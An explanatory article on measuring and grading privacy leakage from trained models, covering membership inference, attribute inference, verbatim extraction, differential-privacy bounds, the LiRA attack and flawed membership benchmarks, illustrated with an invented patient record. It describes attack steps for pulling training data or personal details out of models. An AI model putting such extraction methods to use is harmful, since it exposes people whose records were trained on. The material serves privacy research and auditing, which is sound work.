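# Grading information leakage from AI models, from membership signals to verbatim text

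## What can a model leak, and what would it mean to grade the leak?

An AI model leaks information when someone can use it to learn about the text, images or records its developer trained it on, or about the documents and messages people gave it later. The leak can range from a faint statistical sign that a certain record was in the training data to a whole page of that data, word for word. Researchers measure leakage by attacking models and counting how often the attacks succeed. Many of these evaluations produce a yes-or-no result. A grade would instead show what kind of information leaked and how much harm the leak could cause.

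### How a model comes to hold its training data

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, the developer runs real text through the program and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually do this by minimizing the loss, which for a given passage is the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities the model gives to the passage's tokens. The loss reaches zero only when every token in the passage gets a probability of 1. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) therefore points out that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize what follows every prefix in the training set.

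The program produces text by picking a next token, appending it to the prompt and repeating the calculation. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales would probably produce "time". The program can take the most probable token at each step or draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can lead to different text on different tries.

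Memorization is a concern when a passage appears in only a few documents, unlike "once upon a time", which appears in thousands of stories. Carlini and colleagues picked 1,800 suspicious samples from the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, and identified 604 of them as memorized training text. One gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Researchers had long assumed that large models would not store rare passages, because the models did about as well on new text as on their training text. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on other text, but that average did not reveal the individual passages it had memorized.

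Memorization and extraction are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A model has memorized a training example if its weights encode that example, whether or not anyone ever gets it out. Extraction is getting it out. (Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "extraction" for deliberate attempts and call any such output, deliberate or not, "regurgitation".) Testing with prompts can detect only extraction, so it can miss a lot of memorization. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", its most probable continuation gave the first 25 digits of π correctly. With "pi is 3.14159" it gave 799. The weights were the same both times, so they already encoded most of those digits when the shorter prompt failed to produce them. Similarly, a filter on a finished product can stop a memorized passage from reaching users, but the passage stays in the weights.

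### One patient record, four levels

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its patients' files. One file belongs to Anna Brandt, an invented patient aged 48. It contains her phone number, a diagnosis of depression, and a doctor's note that begins "Patient reports poor sleep since March".

An insurer that already has a copy of the file might run it through the model, find that the model gives its tokens unusually high probabilities, and conclude that the hospital trained on it. This is membership inference, and the insurer learns only that the record was in the training data. A colleague who knows Anna's age and one of her medicines might enter both and see which diagnosis the model produces. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2023) calls this attribute inference and defines it as using a model to learn unknown attributes of a training record from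 partial information about it. A stranger might type Anna's name followed by "phone:" and receive her number, which is entity-level leakage, the disclosure of details tied to a named person or organisation. Someone who types the note's opening words might get the rest back exactly as the doctor wrote it. This is verbatim extraction, or near-verbatim extraction if a small, stated number of words differ.

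The four levels of leakage are membership, an attribute, an entity's details and text. Each level describes the kind of thing the attacker recovered. Severity, meaning how much harm follows, is separate. The reproduced note may or may not be worse for Anna than the phone number, depending on who is asking and what they already know. The attackers also start with different information, since the insurer needed the whole file to learn one fact about it, while the stranger needed only a name.

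### Counting successes, and subtracting the lucky guesses

An auditor testing for membership needs patients whose files the hospital used in training (members) and some whose files it did not (non-members). Say there are 100 of each, and the attack labels 30 of the members and 5 of the non-members as "used in training". The attack's true positive rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 5%. A looser cut-off would correctly label more members but also wrongly label more non-members, so a single pair of rates describes only one setting of the attack.

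The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes an attack's performance across all settings. It equals the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 9, 6 and 3, and three non-members score 7, 4 and 2, the member scores higher in six of the nine member and non-member pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

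Averages of this sort can hide the people at risk. One attack might flag 10 of 1,000 members and none of 1,000 non-members, while another flags 510 members and 500 non-members. Both are right 50.5% of the time, but the first exposes ten people with no false alarms, while the second is close to worthless. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. *ReCaLL* (2024), which presents a membership attack, uses a false positive rate of 1%.

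For attributes the main trap is the lucky guess. If 12 in 100 patients have depression, an attacker with no model at all can answer "no depression" every time and be right 88% of the time. That is the baseline success. An attacker who uses the model and is right 91% of the time has an impressive-looking score but an advantage of only 3 percentage points. Some papers rescale the advantage so that certainty equals 1. Salem and colleagues divide it by the room left above the baseline:

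advantage = (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here that gives 0.03/0.12, or 0.25. The same 3 points above a coin-flip baseline of 50% would give only 0.06, so a reader needs to know which version a paper uses.

Even a real advantage does not prove that the model memorized anyone, because a good medical model should be able to infer likely diagnoses for patients outside its training data. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memorization from inference in a model trained on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. They compared 300 training patients who had a depression diagnosis with 300 such patients whose records they had held out of training. For each patient, they entered just enough of the record to single it out, with no mention of depression, and generated 20 continuations. At the model's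 best stage of training, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the held-out patients, against 11% to 12% for comparable patients without the diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the training patients would have counted 982 disclosures. The model picked up some signal of depression, but training on a patient's own record added nothing measurable. The researchers caution that their prompts were deliberately short and that the result does not exclude memorization.

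A second experiment did find some memorization. Stibbe and colleagues trained another copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict a random label. The AUC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones. The trace was faint across the large population and strong for few individuals. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the AUC was 1.000, so the method can detect heavy memorization.

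### What statistical agencies already knew

Comparing an attacker's success with what they could have guessed anyway is older than machine learning. Census bureaus have always had to publish tables about groups without giving away facts about the people in them. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) adopted a definition of disclosure that is nearly the same as the idea of advantage. Under this definition, which came from the statistician Tore Dalenius, a disclosure takes place if a release lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without it.

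The definition is broad, and the statisticians divided it into categories. If a table shows that all 30 benefit recipients in a county are black, it discloses each recipient's race exactly. If it shows that 28 of the 30 are black, a reader who knows that a neighbour receives the benefit can infer only a 0.93 probability that the neighbour is black. The committee classed this as probability-based disclosure and let each agency decide whether to prevent it. It also separated the level of risk from the acceptability of that risk, which depended on how sensitive the data were and what a disclosure might do to the person.

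In the late 1980s, *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata* (Duncan and Lambert) distinguished identity disclosure, in which someone links a released record to a particular person, from attribute disclosure, in which someone learns a sensitive fact about that person. European statistical institutes still use both terms, and *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines them in its opening chapter. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) explains that either can happen without the other. If Anna's record could be any of five in a file, and all five show depression, an intruder learns her diagnosis without finding her record. If the intruder finds her record but it contains nothing confidential, only identity disclosure has occurred. Domingo-Ferrer treats membership disclosure as a third type,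 arguably weaker than the other two, though it can reveal a diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the same disease.

### Three things a "continuum" can mean

Brown, Lee and colleagues write in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that "privacy is not a binary variable". Few researchers would disagree, but they do not all use the same scale. Brown and colleagues refer to how private information is, from an encyclopedia article to somebody's search history. Suri's dissertation, *Inference Privacy in Machine Learning* (2024), describes a spectrum from facts about a whole population to facts about one user or record. For grading, it helps to separate how much an attacker recovers, how likely the recovery is, and how much harm follows.

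Models can leak the same amount of text with different likelihoods. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave several sizes of Meta's LLaMA 1 model the same opening from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that each would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The probability was about 35% for the 30-billion-parameter version, so a user would need fewer than three tries on average. The other versions also met the paper's threshold for memorization, one success in a thousand tries, but were less likely to reproduce the quotation.

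A model can leak a lot of text without doing harm. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce the entire MIT software licence, which is meant to be copied. Their 604 memorized samples also included contact details for 16 private individuals. A phone number is only a few characters long, but leaking one can do far more damage than leaking a licence of several paragraphs. The harm also depends on whose number it is, since a company usually wants its number known.

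A model can also be more likely to leak harmless information than harmful information. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model of patient histories. The histories it predicted best consisted mostly of routine laboratory codes, often with normal values. It produced sensitive diagnoses much less readily. When given the first ten codes of a patient's record, it produced a sensitive infectious-disease diagnosis in more than 30% of continuations for only six prompts. A low white blood cell count reveals little about a patient, but an HIV diagnosis may be what the patient most wanted to keep private.

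### What a pass or a fail leaves out

A pass/fail evaluation fixes an attack, a measure and a cut-off, and reports only which side of the cut-off the model fell on. In the usual extraction test, for example, the evaluator prompts the model with the beginning of a training passage, takes its most probable continuation, and records a success only if that continuation matches the original exactly. A passage that random sampling would produce once in three tries can count as a failure, just like one that it would never produce.

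Tonekaboni and colleagues built a pass/fail test for sensitive diagnoses that flagged prompts when the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of continuations. One flagged prompt contained a very low count of a certain immune cell, and the model produced HIV, which is a reasonable medical inference. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost no other detail, and the model produced alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers judged the second prompt a failure and marked it for further investigation, but a cut-off of 32% would have missed it. Even with the 30% cut-off, a person had to read both prompts to see that only the second looked like a possible leak.

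A single numerical score can conceal as much as a verdict. *Leak It* (2026) reports membership attacks on language models that did no better than a "blind" method with no access to the model, while the same kind of audit missed individual documents that the models reproduced word for word. It recommends reporting extraction document by document, broken down by type of text, instead of a single AUC. A graded report on the hospital's model would therefore have to give at least the level of each leak, the attacker's success next to the baseline, and some judgement of severity.

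It is not obvious that evaluations should report all of that. One number might be enough if differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, covers every level. The four levels might not form an order, in which case a single grade would also mislead. And the hospital still has to either release its model or withhold it, and a judge applying a legal test still has to rule for one side. Grading is worth the extra work only if it would change some of those decisions or reveal a leak that a pass would have hidden.

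## Can one mathematical measure cover every level?

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a trained model, comes closest to a single measure for all four levels of leakage. If Anna Brandt's file can hardly change the hospital's model, an attacker gains little from the hospital having used it, whether they want to find out if her file was in the data, what her diagnosis is, what her phone number is or what her doctor's note says word for word. The same limit applies to all of these attacks, but the protection it gives against each differs enormously.

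### How much can one record change the model?

Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs on the same files produce different models. Differential privacy therefore compares probabilities. Imagine that the hospital trains once with Anna's file and once without it, and pick any outcome, such as "the model completes Anna's name with her phone number". A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes E and every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record,

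Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

One record can make an outcome at most e^ε times as likely (e is about 2.718). This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

Randomized response, an old survey method, satisfies the definition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have depression, and each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but a researcher with thousands of answers can estimate how many people have depression. At an ε of about 2.2, people tell the truth 90% of the time. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) uses this example to argue that the guarantee is nearly meaningless at large values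 of ε.

The δ allows a small extra probability beyond the limit set by ε. A hospital that published one complete file, chosen at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. Developers therefore try to keep δ tiny.

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on each weight update and then adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model.

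### The guarantee as a limit on a membership test

The inequality is equivalent to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker has the trained model, Anna's file and every other record in the training data, and must decide whether the hospital trained on her file. If the attacker's false positive rate is α, the true positive rate cannot exceed e^ε·α + δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker can identify at most 7.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and at most 37% at a rate of 5%.

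Swapping the two datasets gives another limit, which matters when false positives are common. Both limits fit into one function:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^−ε·(1 − δ − α)}

At a false positive rate of α, the attacker must miss at least a share f(α) of members, so they can catch at most 1 − f(α). A real training procedure usually satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and each pair gives a somewhat different curve f. A more general version of the guarantee, f-differential privacy (f-DP), replaces the pair with a whole curve, which can describe the protection more exactly.

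### Attacks as guessing games

Salem and colleagues describe attacks as games, as cryptographers do when they define security. A referee picks a secret, trains a model and gives the model to the attacker, who tries to guess the secret. In the membership game, the secret is the result of a coin flip that decided whether Anna's file went into the training data. In the attribute game it is her diagnosis, and in the reconstruction game it is her whole file. If the attacker starts with the same knowledge and access each time, the games differ only in what the attacker has to guess.

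Measuring reconstruction requires a rule for how close a guess must be to count as a success. Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes proposed one in 2022, called reconstruction robustness. A training procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attacker can reconstruct the missing record to within an error of η with probability above γ. If the error is the number of wrong words in a doctor's note, an η of 0 counts only a verbatim copy as a success, while an η of 2 also counts copies with one or two wrong words. The same definition therefore covers both verbatim and near-verbatim extraction, with a different η for each.

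Published games often differ in several ways at once. The attacker may get the model's weights or only its answers, and the target record may be drawn at random or chosen by the attacker, who can pick an unusual one that will be easier to recognise. A difference in success rates between two games may therefore reflect their rules more than the kind of secret being attacked. Salem and colleagues conclude that no single game suits every purpose. Some attacks can also be converted into others. For example, *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows that a sufficiently accurate membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack under certain conditions.

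Differential privacy limits an attacker's success in all the games about individual records, but not in property inference, where the attacker wants a fact about the dataset as a whole. For example, a rival hospital might want to know what share of the patients have HIV. Removing one patient's file barely changes that share, so a guarantee about single files does little to hide it. Salem and colleagues prove that a model can be secure against the strongest attack on individual records and still be vulnerable to property inference.

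### Secrets with many possible values

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) proposes a measure that accounts for how much easier it is to guess a coin flip than a ten-digit number. An attacker tries to guess a secret that takes one of M values, knowing in advance how likely each value is. With M = 2, the task is membership inference. With M = 3, it could be guessing which of three variants of a gene someone has, and with M = 10 billion, it is reconstructing a ten-digit number. The paper scores the attacker by the rescaled advantage, which equals 1 when the attacker is certain to guess correctly.

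Their bound comes from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory about how often a guesser must be wrong. The reasoning starts from how uncertain the secret is. A fair coin flip holds 1 bit of uncertainty, and a random ten-digit number holds about 33 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 33 times is roughly 10 billion. Differential privacy limits the average number of bits that the trained model can carry about the secret. Subtracting those bits leaves the attacker's remaining uncertainty, and Fano's inequality converts that into a minimum error rate. If all M values are equally likely and the model carries I bits about the secret, the result simplifies to

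success ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ M

One leaked bit can reveal the result of a coin flip, but it leaves about 32 bits of the ten-digit number unknown. The formula then caps the attacker's chance of guessing the number at around 6%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a developer can allow a larger ε when the secret has more possible values, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, M. They compare an ε of 1 for membership with an ε of about 23 for a secret with 10 billion values. By their own method, though, the bounds on the attacker's success at both settings are at or very close to 1, so neither rules out near-certain success. The scaling is useful, but it doesn't show that an ε of 23 is safe for phone numbers.

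Another difficulty is that an average can conceal a rare but complete leak. A procedure that revealed the entire ten-digit number in one training run out of 33, and nothing in the others, would also leak one bit on average. A guarantee with a small ε and a δ of zero is much stricter. At ε = 2, the attacker's chance of guessing the number could rise from one in 10 billion to only about seven in 10 billion.

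Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, then tried to infer which of three variants of a gene a patient had. An attacker who always guessed the most common variant would be right 36.7% of the time. The researchers found a level of noise that capped the rescaled advantage at about 0.1, which means a success rate of at most about 43%, while making the model's predictions only moderately worse. The corresponding ε was about 2. Judging by ε alone, the risk would seem much greater.

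Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on a sentence about an invented man's credit card number, with the number replaced by one token drawn at random from the model's 50,256-token vocabulary. The attacker compared each token's probability before and after fine-tuning and picked the token whose log probability had risen most. Over 1,000 runs for each setting, the attacks stayed below the theoretical limit, which was an advantage of about 0.5 at an ε of 6 (in a related version of differential privacy). Guo and colleagues regard this as meaningful protection, but an attacker at that limit could still recover about half of the secrets, when blind guessing would almost never succeed.

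*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous data, such as measurements. It proves that accurate reconstruction is impossible when the privacy budget is far below the target's entropy, the same idea of uncertainty that Guo and colleagues use.

### One bound for every guess

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, need to know much less about the secret. They prove that an attacker's success at any of the three tasks in their title is at most

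1 − f(baseline)

For re-identification, they count an attack as successful if the attacker produces a description that fits the missing record and none of the others.

If the hospital left Anna's file out of the training data, the model would contain nothing from it, so an attacker using the model would guess right no more often than the baseline. Differential privacy limits how much adding one file can raise the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess. The same reasoning applies whether the attacker is guessing a diagnosis, a phone number or a paragraph. The bound holds even for an attacker who knows every other training record, so it also holds for attackers who know less.

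With ε = 2 and δ close to 0, the formula gives these limits:

| What the attacker must guess | Baseline | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely values | 1/2 | about 93% |
| One of 100 equally likely values | 1/100 | about 7.4% |
| One of a billion equally likely values | one in a billion | about 7 in a billion |

The same guarantee can thus let an attacker guess a coin flip almost every time and a long random number almost never. This is why Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues could say, in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023), that preventing reconstruction takes less noise than preventing membership inference. They had already proved the formula for reconstruction. For the long number, though, δ matters a great deal. With a δ of one in 100,000, the formula would allow a success rate of about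 one in 100,000, more than a thousand times higher than 7 in a billion.

The 93% figure for the even guess is too pessimistic. An attacker that accurate might need a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 7%, but at ε = 2, a false positive rate of 7% limits the true positive rate to about 52%. The best balance is 88% true positives and 12% false positives, which makes the attacker right 88% of the time. The formula for this tighter limit is (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

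The gap is also large for Anna's diagnosis. Depression affects 12% of patients, so the baseline is 88%, and the general formula allows up to 98% at ε = 2. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter bound for secrets with two possible values, which allows only 88.1%. An auditor could truthfully report that the model adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the attacker's success rate.

Anna might not find this reassuring. The attack that reaches 88.1% flags 88% of the patients with depression and 12% of the others. Because far more patients don't have depression, about half of those flagged do, so if the attack flags Anna, the attacker's estimate that she has depression rises from 12% to about 50%. Overall accuracy barely moves because the false alarms nearly cancel out the extra correct answers.

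In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) show how to use such beliefs directly. The data holder first decides what odds an attacker may reach after seeing the release, then converts that limit into an ε.

### One census, several readings

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census, and the reported risk depends heavily on how it is calculated. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level data, which has an ε of 10.6 at a δ of one in 10 billion. They compared three estimates of how far the release could raise an attacker's success above the baseline in the worst case, all for the same amount of noise. A standard formula that uses only ε and δ gives more than 99 percentage points. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes's method, which uses a different summary of the noise, gives 73, and the f-DP curve gives 52. A developer who relies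 on this tighter analysis can also add less noise for the same estimated risk, about 20% less in one of the researchers' tests.

The 52 points are a maximum over all baselines, and most attackers would gain less. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, show that a single worst-case gap gives loose limits for rare events, whereas a curve can give tight ones. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, Kulynych and colleagues put the gain from the census release at under 0.001 percentage points. Such a small gain is not in itself evidence of strong protection, because anyone who always answers "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, and no release, including the full medical records, could add more than 0.01 points.

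The Bureau caused more alarm with the larger ε of 19.61 that it announced for the data states use to redraw their voting districts. That ε corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that the figure is the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Combining the two guarantees before converting them to ε gives 17.44.

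Most of the problem comes from converting the guarantee. The Bureau calculated it using zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits the bell-shaped noise it used, and then converted it into one pair of ε and δ. At a false positive rate of 1%, the converted pair would allow an attacker a true positive rate of almost 100%, while the original guarantee limits it to about 70%. Terada and colleagues calculate the ordinary ε that would give the same limit as the original guarantee at each false positive rate. It is about 4.25 at 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%.

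These numbers are much better than 19.61, but 70% is still a high upper limit. It applies to an attacker who knows every other record in the census, and a closer approximation of the Bureau's noise puts the true positive rate at about 49%. The ε that describes the census also changes with the false positive rate. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) translates ε into the parameter of another version of differential privacy and likewise finds many possible conversions, depending on which risk the two guarantees should share. Terada and colleagues recommend reporting a range of values, the false positive rates it covers, and the original guarantee.

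### Measuring leakage in bits

Researchers in quantitative information flow study how secrets leak through computer systems. They want to measure the amount of leakage, "not just its occurrence", in the words of *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011). Their basic quantity is vulnerability, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

Suppose an attacker knows all but the last four digits of Anna's phone number. The vulnerability, or the chance of guessing the number in one try, is one in 10,000. If the model's output narrows the possibilities to eight equally likely numbers, the vulnerability rises to one in eight, which is 1,250 times as high. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so the model has leaked about 10.3 bits. This measure is closely related to differential privacy, and *Differential Privacy* (2011)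 derives a strict limit on it from ε.

Attackers don't always need an exact answer in one try, so researchers replaced the chance of a correct guess with a gain function. The function g(w, x) gives the attacker a score between 0 and 1 for making guess w when the secret is x. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes several kinds. One gives a full score only for the exact secret, another accepts a partly correct guess, and a third gives the attacker k tries. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected score:

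V = max over w of Σ Q(x) · g(w, x)

where Q(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to each possible secret. The leakage is the ratio between the expected score with the model's output and the expected score without it, and its base-2 logarithm gives the leakage in bits.

A gain function can show the harm to Anna that the accuracy figure did not reflect. Suppose an insurer wants above all to avoid customers with depression. It scores 1 for flagging an applicant who has depression, 0.2 for accepting one who does not, and 0 for a mistake. Without the model, the insurer does best by accepting everyone, for an average score of 0.88 × 0.2, or 0.176. With the best attack that ε = 2 permits, its average score rises by 48%, to about 0.26, even though its accuracy improves by only a tenth of a percentage point.

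The same model therefore leaks different amounts to different attackers, and an evaluator has to decide which attacker's goals to measure against. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) notes that different gain functions correspond to different meanings of leakage. For grading, having to choose a gain function is an advantage over a single ε, because the evaluator has to state what the attacker wants. But two evaluators who choose different functions can measure the same attack correctly and report different numbers of bits.

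### What these measures leave out

A gain function describes what the attacker gains, but Anna may lose far more. An advertiser might earn a few cents from knowing her diagnosis, while she might lose her job if the advertiser passed it on. Differential privacy has no term for harm, so its formula sets the same limit for an HIV diagnosis and a harmless laboratory result if both have the same baseline. Salem and colleagues point out that the consequences of an attack depend largely on its goal and on the sensitivity of the training data, neither of which appears in the attacker's success rate.

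The baseline can also be hard to estimate. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) compares earlier limits on reconstruction, several of which assume that all candidates are equally likely. That assumption works for a random ten-digit number but not for a doctor's note, where someone who has read "Patient reports poor" can make a good guess at the next word. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safer by choosing a baseline that is too low, and they want the choice to be transparent and well justified.

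Repetition can greatly weaken the protection. Suppose the chance of guessing Anna's phone number without the model is one in a billion, and the hospital guarantees ε = 2 for each file. If her number appears in one file, an attacker's chance of getting it cannot exceed about 7 in a billion. If it appears in ten files, the factor of 7.4 can apply ten times over, and the limit rises to 49%, even though the hospital has kept its guarantee for each file.

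The hospital could avoid some of this by changing the privacy unit, which *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) defines as the entity whose privacy the guarantee protects. If the unit is a patient, all ten of Anna's files count as one record, and the limit returns to 7 in a billion. But her number might also be in her husband's file because she is his emergency contact, and under a guarantee for each patient, that copy counts as his data.

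Choosing the unit to protect is harder for models trained on the open internet, where information about one person can appear in many unlinked documents. Kulynych and colleagues consider a single document more practical there, but caution that their limits then describe the risk to a document, not to a person. Two developers can both report ε = 2 and give the same person very different protection if one measured it per document and the other per person.

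## How is membership measured, and when is membership itself the harm?

To find out whether the hospital trained its model on Anna Brandt's file, an attacker needs a number that tends to differ between training records and other records. The obvious choice is the model's loss, because training lowers it on the files the hospital uses. The simplest attack computes the loss on Anna's file and labels her a member of the training set if the loss is below a fixed cut-off.

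*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* describes a test of this loss attack on an image classifier, with 25,000 training pictures and 25,000 others. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely to be members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time, so it could reliably identify some non-members but no members.

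A membership test that uses the same loss cut-off for every record fails because some records are easy to predict. Any decent medical model will have a low loss on a file full of routine results, even if it was trained without that file, so the test wrongly classifies the file as training data.

### Comparing models with and without one record

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, compares how a model treats this particular file after training on it and after training without it. It has four steps:

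1. Train many reference models on data similar to the hospital's, half of them with Anna's file and half without.
2. Get the probability p that each reference model gives to the right answer for her file, and convert it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which raw probabilities do not.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models trained with her file and another to the scores from the models trained without it.
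4. Get the score from the hospital's own model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose the model predicts diagnoses. On average, the reference models trained with Anna's file score 4 (a probability of about 98% for her true diagnosis), and those trained without it score 1 (about 73%). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model scores 3.9. At that point the "with" curve is about 67 times as high as the "without" curve, so the score is strong evidence that the hospital used her file.

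Another patient has an easy file, and the two averages are 4 and 3.8. The hospital's model scores 3.9 again, but the curves are equally high at that score, so the attacker learns nothing. The loss attack would have treated the two patients identically because both score 3.9.

Even a ratio of 67 does not prove membership. If the attacker thought beforehand that Anna had a 1 in 10 chance of being in the data, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:1, a probability of 88%.

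LiRA takes a lot of compute. Most of the tests in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* used 256 reference models. Another version needs less compute and did only slightly worse. It trains only models without the target record, before the attacker has chosen a target, then checks whether the attacked model's score is suspiciously high for a non-member.

### Why the false positive rate has to be very low

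LiRA and the loss attack had similar accuracy on the image classifier, 63.8% and 59.4%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss attack found none. An older attack was the least accurate of the three, at 53.5%, but still found 2.2% of the members at the same false positive rate.

The AUC has the same weakness because it also counts cut-offs that are useless to an attacker, where the attack wrongly flags more than half of the non-members.

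False alarms matter so much because non-members usually far outnumber members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged people who really are members:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose an insurer tests 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. An attack with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 300 members and 450 non-members, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 40%. An attack with a true positive rate of 7.3% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 73 members and 9 non-members, for a precision of 89%. If only 100 of the 10,000 were members, the second attack's precision would drop to 42%.

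An auditor often doesn't know p. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore prefers true and false positive rates, which don't depend on it.

### Benchmarks that a program can pass without the model

Training hundreds of reference models is rarely practical for a large language model, and it may not help much. The strongest large-scale attack by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in typical training. Researchers had reported AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for several attacks that need less compute, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed why such figures are unreliable.

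Developers seldom publish a random set of texts held out of training, so researchers had to assemble non-members themselves. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and event pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model trained between those dates could have learned only from the first group. But a person can often tell the two groups apart just by reading them.

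Das and colleagues wrote "blind" attacks that do this without querying a model. One labels a passage a "member" if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack that did query a model. A classifier that only counts words found 94.7%.

Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. These are the shares of members found on five of them:

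| Benchmark | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the differences between members and non-members were tiny. The Gutenberg benchmark drew both groups from the same publication years, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, so links ending in ".htm" identified the older uploads. In the caption benchmark, the non-members came from a translation program that almost never produced Russian letters.

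Das and colleagues trained the word-counting classifiers on labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker may not have. The date rule needed no such training and still won on WikiMIA. The published attacks' scores on these benchmarks can't show whether the attacks extract anything from the models.

Splitting texts at random into training and test sets fixes this problem. Dates and wording then have the same distribution in both groups, so a blind attack should do no better than chance, and any success beyond that has to come from the model. The main version of the benchmark MIMIR draws its members from the training set of the Pile, a public collection of training text, and its non-members from the Pile's official test set.

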